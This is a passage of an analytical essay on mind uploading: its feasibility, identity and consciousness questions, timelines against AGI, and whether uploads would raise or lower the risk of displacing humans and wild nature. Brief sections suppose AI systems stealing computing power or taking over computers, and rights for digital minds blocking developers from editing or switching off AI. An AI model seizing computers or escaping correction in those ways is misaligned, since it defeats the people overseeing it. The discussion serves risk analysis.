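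Wealthy people in the technology industry already disagree about whether they want to be uploaded. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed up with the startup Nectome to have his brain preserved for uploading. The investor Peter Thiel wants technology to make people immortal but told an interviewer, "I'd rather have my body." Émile Torres, a philosopher who opposes replacing humans, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who plans to upload may fear only final extinction, and could sincerely promise to protect "humanity" while meaning a future with no biological humans.

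### What uploads would bring with them

The case for trusting uploads is that a scan good enough to copy a person would also copy her love for her children and the woods behind her house. Soares's worry about getting a designed AI to care about humans at all would therefore not arise. Her friends would also have known her for decades, which is better evidence of her character than laboratory tests. If Christiano is right that a very weak motive could be enough to save humanity, ordinary affection would be more than enough.

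But people with these attachments have cleared much of the world's forest. When they protect land, they do it partly from affection and partly because they need clean water and fish. Uploads would keep only the affection, but they also wouldn't need to grow food, which is the main reason people clear forests.

Uploads' family ties would protect people better than forests, and those ties might weaken if uploads ran faster than humans. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience 20,000 years while a baby granddaughter grew up. Uploads could run more slowly to stay close to biological relatives, but they would then get less work done than their competitors.

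Most uploads might not want a large population. Bill Woolsey, commenting on one of Caplan's posts on Econlib (2016), pointed out that people with birth control don't have as many children as they can, and asked why uploads would want as many uploads as possible. Another commenter, Mark Bahner, answered that a million or a billion times as many researchers could make spectacular progress on cancer, batteries and solar panels. An employer could therefore want more copies without valuing population growth for its own sake. The families that agreed to be copied would supply them.

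### How long attachments might last

Uploaded people could alter their own minds, and Moravec expected them to start soon after uploading. Running at a thousand times human speed, they would find almost everything boring, so he thought they would first make themselves slower to get bored and then enlarge their memories. He expected them later to exchange skills and memories with others until each remembered mostly other people's lives.

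*Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) gives an economic reason to go further. Moravec estimates that a human brain would take up to 10¹⁵ bits of storage, and supposes a simulated body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much. An upload that gave up its simulated body could save 99.9% of its storage. It would still be at a disadvantage against programs designed for their work, so it might replace its senses and then its innermost thought processes with parts bought from AIs. Moravec thinks the resulting mind might be wonderfully clear but "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

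Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* also lists the ability to modify one's own motives as an advantage of digital minds, including uploads. But an upload that loved its children would have good reason to refuse an edit that ended that love. The philosopher Nicholas Agar suspects most parents would find the thought of no longer caring about their children as chilling as the thought of being unable to protect them. Side effects are therefore a greater danger to these attachments than deliberate changes.

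Suppose an upload edits itself once for each year it experiences, and each edit has a 1% chance of accidentally destroying its love of forests. If it runs at a thousand times human speed, it makes a thousand edits per calendar year. After one calendar year, about one upload in 23,000 would still love forests. If the chance per edit were 0.01%, about 90% would. Uploads could reduce the risk by saving a copy before each edit and asking the copy whether it approved of the result.

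Selection would be slow to remove an attachment to nature that took up few resources. Suppose indifferent uploads double in number every year, while nature lovers grow by 99% a year because they put a few resources into nature reserves. The indifferent ones would take about 900 years to go from 1% of the population to half. If the reserves cut the nature lovers' growth to 50% a year, it would take about 16 years. But an indifferent minority could clear a forest long before it became a majority, so the nature lovers would also have to be able to stop it.

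### Life in the data banks

Moravec proposed a way for uploads to preserve other species without preserving their habitats. He suggested transferring the minds of large-brained animals, such as dolphins, elephants and whales, into computers so that their thoughts and skills could become part of our culture. (The largest known animal brain, the sperm whale's, is about six times as big as ours, though Moravec thought some might be twenty times as big.) For organisms with little or no nervous system, data banks would hold information about their genes and physical make-up. The simplest might contribute little more than their DNA sequence. He thought this knowledge might be safer in data banks spread through the universe than in living things, which can lose genes when conditions change.

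Storing genomes would be easy. A human genome takes up less than a gigabyte. At one gigabyte each, the genomes of ten million species would fit on a few hundred large hard drives.

But a stored genome is not surviving life, because a file doesn't feed, grow or reproduce. The file contains no DNA, only a record of the order of DNA's letters. In von Neumann's terms, it is the tape of instructions without the constructor that carries them out. In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute built a bacterial genome from a computer file, but they had to put it into a living cell of a related species before it could do anything. If no cells were left, the uploads would have to build the first one. Storing one genome per species would also leave out most of the variation within each species and everything its members learned from each other.

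A frozen seed is different because it contains real DNA in real cells and may still grow. A seed bank could keep some DNA-based life going, in a very reduced form, as long as somebody looked after it.

Peter Gerdes, commenting on another of Caplan's Econlib posts, asked whether humans could go extinct once uploads existed. He thought that making synthetic egg and sperm cells and assembling a human genome would be much easier than scanning a brain, so uploads could bring humans back whenever they liked. If he is right, extinction might be reversible, but humans would stay extinct until somebody chose to bring them back. Uploads that had let a forest die because they wanted the land would have little reason to give the land back.

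### Rating futures without humans

How bad one thinks a future without biological humans would be depends partly on how much one values uploads. On 13 June 2016, Econlib published three questions from Caplan, to be answered on a scale from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson gave Earth as it then existed a 2, the Age of Em as he describes it a 5, and the Age of Em a 4.9 if it ends in human extinction within a year.

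Hanson took the questions to be about the value of the entire future, so his 2 rates a future in which nobody ever develops uploads or any other AI and humans eventually die out naturally, not life today. His 5 includes a decent chance that civilisation continues beyond the upload era. On these figures, reaching that era adds thirty times as much value as human extinction a year later would take away.

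Caplan replied that Hanson was treating imminent human extinction as a minor cost of progress. He wasn't worried that robots would wipe out mankind, but he wrote that if they did, it would be the worst thing that ever happened, and even an infinite population of uploads would not make up for it. Hanson answered that losing a tenth of a point is an enormous harm if the total value of the future is enormous. He also mocked Caplan for caring only about creatures made of atoms with eight protons, meaning oxygen, which makes up most of the human body by weight.

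Hanson's answer about scale is correct, but it doesn't remove the disagreement. Someone with his ratings would regret the loss of biological humans but still prefer that future to one without uploads or AI. Caplan argued in another post that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans makes sense only if uploads are conscious. Neither man's rating covers other species. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asked people to judge his book by how accurate its forecasts were, rather than by how much they valued the scenario.

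Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, discusses the same book in the Scientific American article *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* He doubts that humans could live on their investments for long, because uploads clever enough to run the economy should also find a way to take that income. Without some form of welfare from the uploads, he argues, biological humans would go extinct. He thinks the greatest risk is that the uploads might not be conscious, in which case the best part of humanity would be gone forever.

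Baum also asks whether uploads would manage the planet better than we do. Their fast minds might find solutions to global warming or nuclear weapons before these threats became uncontrollable. But if uploads lived in a few giant cities, a few large bombs could destroy nearly all of them, so he calls the balance of risks "murky". Uploads would also be desperate to prevent a nuclear war but have less reason to prevent a failed monsoon, which would hardly affect them.

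Baum thinks uploading is probably decades or centuries away. The neuroscience and imaging research that leads towards it also improves medicine and helps people find landmines. He judges that these benefits probably outweigh the risks for now, but that society may eventually need to restrict some lines of research.

### Agar's wager

If almost everyone refused to upload, uploads might stay rare and their motives might matter little. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that a rational person would refuse. He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room, using an English rule book to choose which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that came in. People outside would think the room understood Chinese, but Searle wouldn't understand a word. Searle concluded that computers, which also follow rules for handling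 symbols, never really think. If Searle is right, an upload has no mind, and a person who destroys their brain to make one dies.

Agar doesn't claim that Searle is right, only that nobody can be sure he is wrong. The choice then looks like this:

| | The upload is you and is conscious | The upload has no mind |
|---|---|---|
| You refuse | You live, with modest improvements to your brain | You live, with the same improvements |
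| You upload | You live, with a far greater intellect | You are dead |

Let p be the chance that the upload has no mind, S the value of the life you would have if you refused, and U the value of a successful uploaded life. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet when

(1 − p) × U > S.

Agar thinks that a p of 20%, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational. At 20%, uploading would be rational if a successful uploaded life (U) were more than 1.25 times as good as the alternative (S). His conclusion therefore depends on U being no higher than that, even though the uploaded person might have an intellect millions of times greater.

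He gives two main reasons. First, S may be very large. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that treatments will one day add more than a year to people's life expectancy every year. Agar expects this to happen before uploading, so people who uploaded would be risking a healthy life of perhaps a thousand years. Second, U may be smaller than it looks. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, though the average payout is the same, because the first million would satisfy most of their wishes. Similarly, people may want to learn languages easily and play better bridge but have few wishes that only a vast intellect could satisfy. Uploading might also destroy some of their present wishes, as in his example of parents who stop caring about their children.

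The argument is much weaker for people who are about to die. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with terminal cancer, who has little to lose. If de Grey's treatments don't arrive first, that exception could cover a great many people, since about 60 million die every year. The wager also assumes that uploading destroys the brain. With a harmless scan, the original would risk nothing by making a copy. Agar objects to such copying because he sees little chance of a stable agreement between humans, whose powers would grow slowly if at all, and uploads, whose powers might grow exponentially.

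### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers thinks that uploads probably would be conscious. He imagines tiny machines that each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place, until no biological neurons are left. He assumes that each replacement works exactly like the original, so the person goes on talking and acting as before. There are three possibilities for what happens to the person's consciousness:

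- It disappears suddenly. At some point, replacing one neuron, or an even smaller part, would have to switch off a whole mind, which seems extremely unlikely.
- It fades. The person would at some stage have lost, say, all experience of colour, while still believing and insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious being could be so out of touch with its own experience.
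- It continues throughout, which he thinks is by far the most plausible.

Agar finds fading easier to accept. He compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease, except that people with Alzheimer's can notice when they fail at tasks they used to manage. Someone with perfect implants would still manage those tasks, so they would have no sign that their mind was shrinking. Asking them wouldn't help, because on either theory they would say they felt fine. Nobody has proposed a test that would settle this, so a cautious person could keep refusing the operation even after millions had gone well.

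Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was uploaded. According to Torres, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a "very technologically sophisticated" and probably very expensive form of suicide. Torres argues that a self can't have duplicates, since one person can't be in France and China at the same time. Chalmers takes this objection seriously. If DigiDave, the upload, isn't Dave while BioDave, the original, is still alive, it is hard to see why destroying BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave.

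One reply Chalmers mentions is that a person survives as whatever most closely continues them, so the upload (DigiDave) is Dave only if the person in the original body (BioDave) is gone. But this makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. A second reply, which follows the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that Dave splits in two. On this view, neither BioDave nor DigiDave is strictly identical to Dave, but each has what matters in survival.

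Gradual replacement gives a stronger argument for survival. If doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months, he still seems to be Dave after the first month, the second, and so on to the end. Otherwise, either a tiny change kills him in one particular month, or he dies gradually without noticing. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive this process and says he would happily undergo it, but he would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain and scan it all at once.

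He also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly electronic brains who behave normally, few will seriously believe that these people have no minds, whatever the truth is. If he is right, fewer people would refuse uploading on Agar's grounds as it became common, and more would accept that uploads have rights.

### A few originals are enough

Even if nearly everybody refused, the upload population could become very large. Suppose one person in ten million agreed, or 800 people worldwide. If they and their copies doubled in number every year, there would be more than eight billion uploads after 24 years. A single upload doubling at the same rate would pass eight billion in 33 years. Agar himself says that people will upload even if it is irrational, because people do many irrational things.

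Some uploads might exist without anyone's informed consent. Hanson suggested that many of the first might be people who had arranged to have their bodies frozen after death, if it was easier to get legal permission to dissect and experiment on their brains. He also warned that if pirates stole one copy of an upload, millions of illegal copies might end up working as slaves. Chalmers considered reconstructing people, such as Albert Einstein, from brain scans, videos, writings and the memories of others. A reconstruction of Einstein could do physics even if it were not the same person.

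The doubts about consciousness and identity would not slow this growth, because an employer who needs a bridge designed cares only whether the upload can design it. If Searle is right, the uploads could cover the land with solar panels without experiencing anything.

Refusal would, however, affect which values the uploads started with. Suppose 30% of people care deeply about wild nature, but they value their bodies and their time outdoors, so only one in a thousand of them uploads. If one in a hundred of everyone else uploads, nature lovers make up about 4% of the first uploads. Conservationists who wanted uploads to protect forests would then have a reason to volunteer, even if they believed the upload would be somebody else.

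## Whether uploading would raise the overall risk

Nobody knows how to do uploading yet, so conservationists can't volunteer for it. AI may be able to run mines and factories long before anyone can upload a mind. Premise 5 compares a world that develops uploading with one that doesn't, and the comparison depends on when the first uploads would arrive and what other machines could do by then.

### How far brain emulation has come

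To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of how its neurons connect, recordings of their activity, and a computer model that fits both. Mapping has advanced the furthest. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Preserving Hope, reports that the FlyWire Consortium completed a wiring map, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain in October 2024. The map contains 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. In June 2026, the journal *Nature* published another map, which traces how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*.

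A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest piece that anyone has densely mapped, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. That is 0.2% of the brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a human brain, and contains 104 fully checked neurons.

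Checking is slow because the programs that trace neurons through stacks of images sometimes cut one neuron in two or join two together. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons, who led the report, estimates that correcting these errors costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. At that price, checking the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost most of the world's economic output for a year. But a tracing program that Google released in 2025 reduces the human work about 80-fold, and Schons expects software to take over almost all of it. He estimates that a first human map would then cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage.

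Recording neural activity is harder to scale up. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, fast enough to catch each neuron firing. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans* cover about half of its 302 neurons for a few minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to prevent complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. Modellers would therefore have to infer what most neurons do from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

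Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed. But the researchers had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

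### The "uploaded" fruit fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and looking for banana, shown beside its flickering digital brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, then announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

According to *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, Eon joined two existing models, one of the fly's brain and one of its body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model then runs for 15 milliseconds, and Eon's software reads a few hand-picked neurons and turns their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers in the body model, which other researchers had already trained, turn these commands into movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, but Eon didn't simulate any of them.

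A few simple rules could therefore produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Eon admitted in a blog post that some of the brain activity on screen was "somewhat decorative", and that the work did not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover the fly's full behaviour. According to the essay, the engineering is useful but the word "uploaded" is wrong.

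In *The digital sphinx*, University of Washington researchers made the same point with an experiment. They connected a model based on the wiring of *C. elegans*, a legless worm, to a virtual fly's body and trained a network between the two by trial and error until the fly walked. A lifelike walk is therefore poor evidence that the right brain is in control. Reviewers for the journal eLife mostly welcomed the warning but asked for more tests, such as shuffling the worm's wiring to see whether it mattered. One pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the fly might have been using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits.

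Carboncopies, a brain emulation foundation, responded to Eon's claim by calling for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Meeting that deadline seems very unlikely because no complete map of a mouse brain exists.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A map made with an electron microscope shows which neurons connect, but very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one affects another. Most maps don't show which receptors are at each connection or which channels let electric charge through the cell membrane. They also can't show hormones and other signalling molecules at work, though these can change how a whole circuit behaves.

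The connections also change as an animal learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the rules for these changes as the critical uncertainty. A model with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. Researchers can't watch the changes over days in a living brain, because the methods that show enough detail destroy the tissue. Small errors in the rules could matter a great deal, since drugs that affect learning and mood can change someone's personality. The essay warns that an uploaded person might be "effectively drunk or insane".

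An upload that couldn't learn would make a poor worker. The contract lawyer in Hanson's example would forget each client as soon as the conversation ended, so nobody would lend money to copy her.

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks whether a map of the brain's wiring could reproduce a mind. He finds it reasonable that a state counts as a belief because of what it does, such as guiding action and supporting further conclusions. A computer might copy that. He is much less sure that the experience of seeing green depends only on what it does. If it also depends on brain chemistry, copying the wiring would not be enough to reproduce it.

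Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people. They would not reproduce any particular person, so they would not be uploads in the sense used here. They might still do human work, but much of the case for trusting uploads would not apply to them, because they would have no friends who had known them for decades and no childhood memories of woods.

### Which would come first

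Schons thinks a good emulation of a fly-sized brain could arrive in three to eight years. His optimistic estimate is that a mouse brain would follow in the 2030s, at a cost of about $1 billion, and a human brain by the late 2040s, for tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also describes human emulation as probably a few decades away. In 2014, Sandberg estimated a 50% chance of it by 2064.

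AI will probably get there before uploads do. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. This is one writer's guess, and doing all human work would also take dexterous robots, which might come later. But if AGI arrived between 2031 and 2036, it would still come more than ten years before Schons's date for human emulation. Uploads are likely to come first only if AI stalls or governments stop it.

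Very capable AI could shorten the wait for uploading by tracing neurons and designing experiments, but people or robots would still have to slice, stain and photograph the tissue. The LessWrong essay estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers, or robots in their place. Researchers would first have to work out how neurons learn and to test the whole method on mice. The essay estimates that uploading would come six months after AGI if everything went right, and more realistically over a year after.

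The first uploads would also be expensive. The same essay estimates that each would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, rented for $40,000 an hour, and would think at most about five times as fast as a person. The essay presents these calculations, many of which were done with the AI model Claude, as rough. At $40,000 an hour, an upload would cost about $350 million a year, and the price would have to halve about twelve times to reach $100,000 a year.

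An H100 draws about 700 watts, so the 20,000 needed for each upload would draw 14 megawatts, as much as Binder's panels could collect from 35 hectares. Panels on all the world's land could power about 430 million such uploads, or 375 trillion if each used only 16 watts, which is Hanson's figure. Large numbers of uploads this inefficient could do great damage, but hardly anyone could afford to run them.

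These estimates support the main objection to premise 5, which is that uploads would add little to the likelihood of displacement if AI can already run mines, chip plants and repair shops. AI could then provide the labour and control that premise 1 requires, and companies could compete to build more machines whether or not uploads exist. Solar panels would shade plants just as much whoever owned them. AI would already be doing anything uploads might do for machine growth, at a lower price.

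### What late uploads could still change

This is a strong objection to the argument from labour, but uploads could still affect premise 4 through politics. The size of that effect depends on how fast the machines multiply. Suppose AI begins to double humanity's energy use every year, and uploads arrive two years later. Energy use would then be about 80 terawatts, which Binder's panels could collect from a little over 1% of the land, and most decisions about forests and farmland would not yet have been made. If energy use doubled every month instead, the panels would cover all the land in a little over eight months, before uploads arrived.

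At $350 million a year, the first uploads would mostly be very rich people or people whom governments paid for. There might be only a few hundred, but they could include the owners of robot companies. Owners who no longer needed to eat might stop supporting limits on their own machines.

Rights for uploads could also make it harder to restrain AI. If a court decides that a program is a person because it thinks and behaves like one, the same reasoning could apply to an AI that behaves the same way. A law written to protect a few hundred uploads might then also protect the AI systems that run millions of factories. Developers now test, edit and switch off programs freely, but they couldn't do that to programs with the rights of a person. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely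 hard to keep those systems safe without mistreating them.

Uploading could also lower the risk. If legislators saw that every new digital person would have a permanent claim to electricity, they might limit the creation of all digital minds, including AIs. Uploads might support such a law because AIs would compete with them for the same computers. So late uploads could change the risk, but it is hard to say whether they would raise or lower it.

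### Slow computers and stolen ones

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that brain emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Hanson had argued against delay for the same reason.

If brain scanning arrives late, the number of uploads could jump suddenly. The LessWrong essay estimates that by the end of 2027 the world will have computing power equal to about 100 million H100s, enough to run 5,000 uploads. If scanning were ready then, uploads could multiply only as fast as people built chips. Suppose instead that scanning took another 25 years, and that by then an upload could run on the equivalent of one H100 and the world had a thousand times as much computing power as in 2027. There would be enough computing power to run 100 billion uploads when the first one started running.

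Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them, because more people would then be among the first emulations. Presumably many scans would be waiting when neuroscientists learned enough to run them, so no single person's copies would have a long head start. Eckersley and Sandberg considered this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario.

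Much of Eckersley and Sandberg's analysis depends on whether thieves can steal computing power. An upload who has to rent a computer for each copy can multiply only as fast as the copies earn money, but one who can break into other people's computers doesn't have to wait. A thief who stole 1% of the world's computing power could run only 50 uploads at the end of 2027, but a billion in the later example. Honest families would lose ground to thieves, and a break-in could also shut down the uploads already running on those computers. A country that expected such an attack might strike first. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore expected emulation to be fairly safe if owners could enforce their rights to computing power, and more likely to destabilise world politics if they couldn't.

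Whether people can secure the computers that run emulations also affects how openly researchers should work. Eckersley and Sandberg thought that if good security is possible, publishing the technology would make it safer, perhaps because no one group could keep it to itself. If all computers are easy to break into, publication might mainly help thieves. Eckersley and Sandberg found some reason to think that good security is possible, and tentatively favoured open research.

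Since they wrote, events have moved towards the order they considered more dangerous. The main shortage now is of data about brains, while computers keep improving, so human emulation may well arrive when there is plenty of hardware to run it. AI systems could also steal computing power, so such theft may become a problem long before then. The AI Security Institute's tests of self-copying partly address this danger. The world will have to deal with AI systems that can take over computers at will, if they emerge, whether or not uploads exist. But if AI makes computers secure first, uploads will arrive in a safer world.

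### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Some opponents of emulation research object to what it would produce along the way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Emulating a person requires an understanding of many parts of the brain, and some are much harder to understand than others.
2. Researchers will solve the easier parts first, so they will be able to make partial emulations long before complete ones.
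3. An AI company doesn't need a complete person. One useful learning method copied from the brain might be enough.
4. Such discoveries are hard to keep secret.
5. So the research will speed up AI for years before it yields an upload, and it may never yield one.

Uploads may be valuable because they keep human attachments, but a partial emulation might have the abilities without the attachments. Machine learning could make this worse, because researchers who didn't know how a group of neurons learned could train an artificial network to fill the gap. The result might be clever but become less like a person over time. Eth (2017) reports that Bostrom thought AI that borrows some features of the brain was a more dangerous route to general intelligence than either ordinary AI or emulation.

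Mapping a brain's wiring is arguably less dangerous than studying how brains learn, because a map of a fly's neurons is of little use to an AI company trying to train a better model. But complete emulation needs both kinds of research, so this argument applies to only part of the field.

The effect also seems small at present. The LessWrong essay estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and this would be a small part of neuroscience. If AGI arrives within ten years, even a partial emulation of a mammal may come too late to help. The argument would be much stronger if AI stalled for decades and companies turned to the brain for ideas. But a long stall would also give uploads their best chance of arriving before AGI, so the potential benefit and the danger of the research would both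 be greatest then.

### Uploads as overseers of AI

Uploads might also help people keep control of AI. A government could copy a few hundred trusted experts, run them faster than human speed and have them check everything powerful AI systems did. They would begin with human values, which designers don't know how to give reliably to an AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that emulation is "not a stable resting point" but might help people build safe AI. On this view, uploads would be useful until competition or changes to their own minds made them less reliable.

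*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives reasons to doubt the plan to have uploads oversee AI. A senior expert costs about $200 an hour, while an hour of an upload's work would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. Developers can inspect an AI's internal workings and test it thoroughly. An upload in a very strange situation might not stay trustworthy. Most importantly, AGI would probably exist before the uploads did. Schons first became interested in emulation because he hoped it would make AI safer, but he says he is now less certain, given how fast AI is advancing.

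The plan looks better if governments agree to halt AI development and use the time to make uploads. The LessWrong essay estimates what $100 million of research would be worth in that case. It supposes that uploads take T = 12 months to build, that the research saves Δ = 0.3 months, and that the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The research makes the difference only if the halt would have collapsed during the time saved. The probability of that is about

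h × Δ × e^(−hT).

This is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ / (e × T), or about 0.9%. Faster research makes little difference if the halt is almost certain to last, because there is enough time anyway, or if it collapses at once, because there is no time to benefit. The author uses 0.3% as a more realistic figure, then multiplies it by a 1% chance that the world agrees to a halt and that uploads would be useful, and by the ten-percentage-point cut in catastrophe risk if uploads arrive in time. This gives three in a million.

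Three in a million of the people alive today is about 24,000. If the catastrophe meant human extinction, the research would save a life for about every $4,200, which compares well with most charities. According to the essay, other work on AI safety would still do more good for the money.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose displacement has a probability of 0.20 if AI able to run industry comes first, and 0.30 if uploads come first. If q is the chance that uploads come first, the overall probability is

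P = (1 − q) × 0.20 + q × 0.30.

If emulation research raises q, the probability that uploads come first, from 5% to 10%, the overall probability of displacement, P, rises from 20.5% to 21%. If displacement instead has only a 10% probability when uploads come first, the same research lowers P by half a percentage point. The effect is small either way because uploads probably come second.

Uploading research can reverse the result if it also affects AI. Suppose uploads are the safer route, but the research speeds up AI and raises the probability of displacement when AI comes first from 0.20 to 0.21. The last row shows that this change removes the benefit. All the numbers are invented.

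| Displacement if uploads come first | Displacement if AI comes first | P before the research | P after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.205 | 0.210 | +0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.195 | 0.190 | −0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.20, then 0.21 | 0.195 | 0.199 | +0.004 |

The formula also leaves out uploads that arrive after AI. A few of these could matter more through their political influence than a large workforce of early uploads. Suppose AI comes first 95% of the time, and in half of those cases uploads appear while people can still decide what happens to the land. If the uploads' influence raises the probability of displacement from 0.20 to 0.22, the overall risk rises by 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0095, almost twice the effect in the first row. If their influence lowers the probability to 0.18, the overall risk falls by the same amount.

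An estimate of 0.30 is more plausible than 0.10 if computers are fast, security is weak, or copy families compete without restraint. Slow computers, strong security, and uploads who keep their attachments and can enforce limits on copying would all favor the lower figure.

The risk also depends on why uploads came before AI. If governments had halted AI, they would have shown that they could restrain a profitable technology, and they might restrain self-replicating machines too. Displacement would then be less likely, but not only because of the uploads. If uploads came first only because AI turned out to be very difficult, there would be no such evidence about governments, and the machines would lack the labour that uploads could supply.

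Uploading could also reduce the risk of one grade of displacement while increasing the risk of another. Uploads who cared about their families but not about wild nature might protect people but cover the forests with solar panels, making human extinction less likely and the loss of most wild plants and animals more likely.
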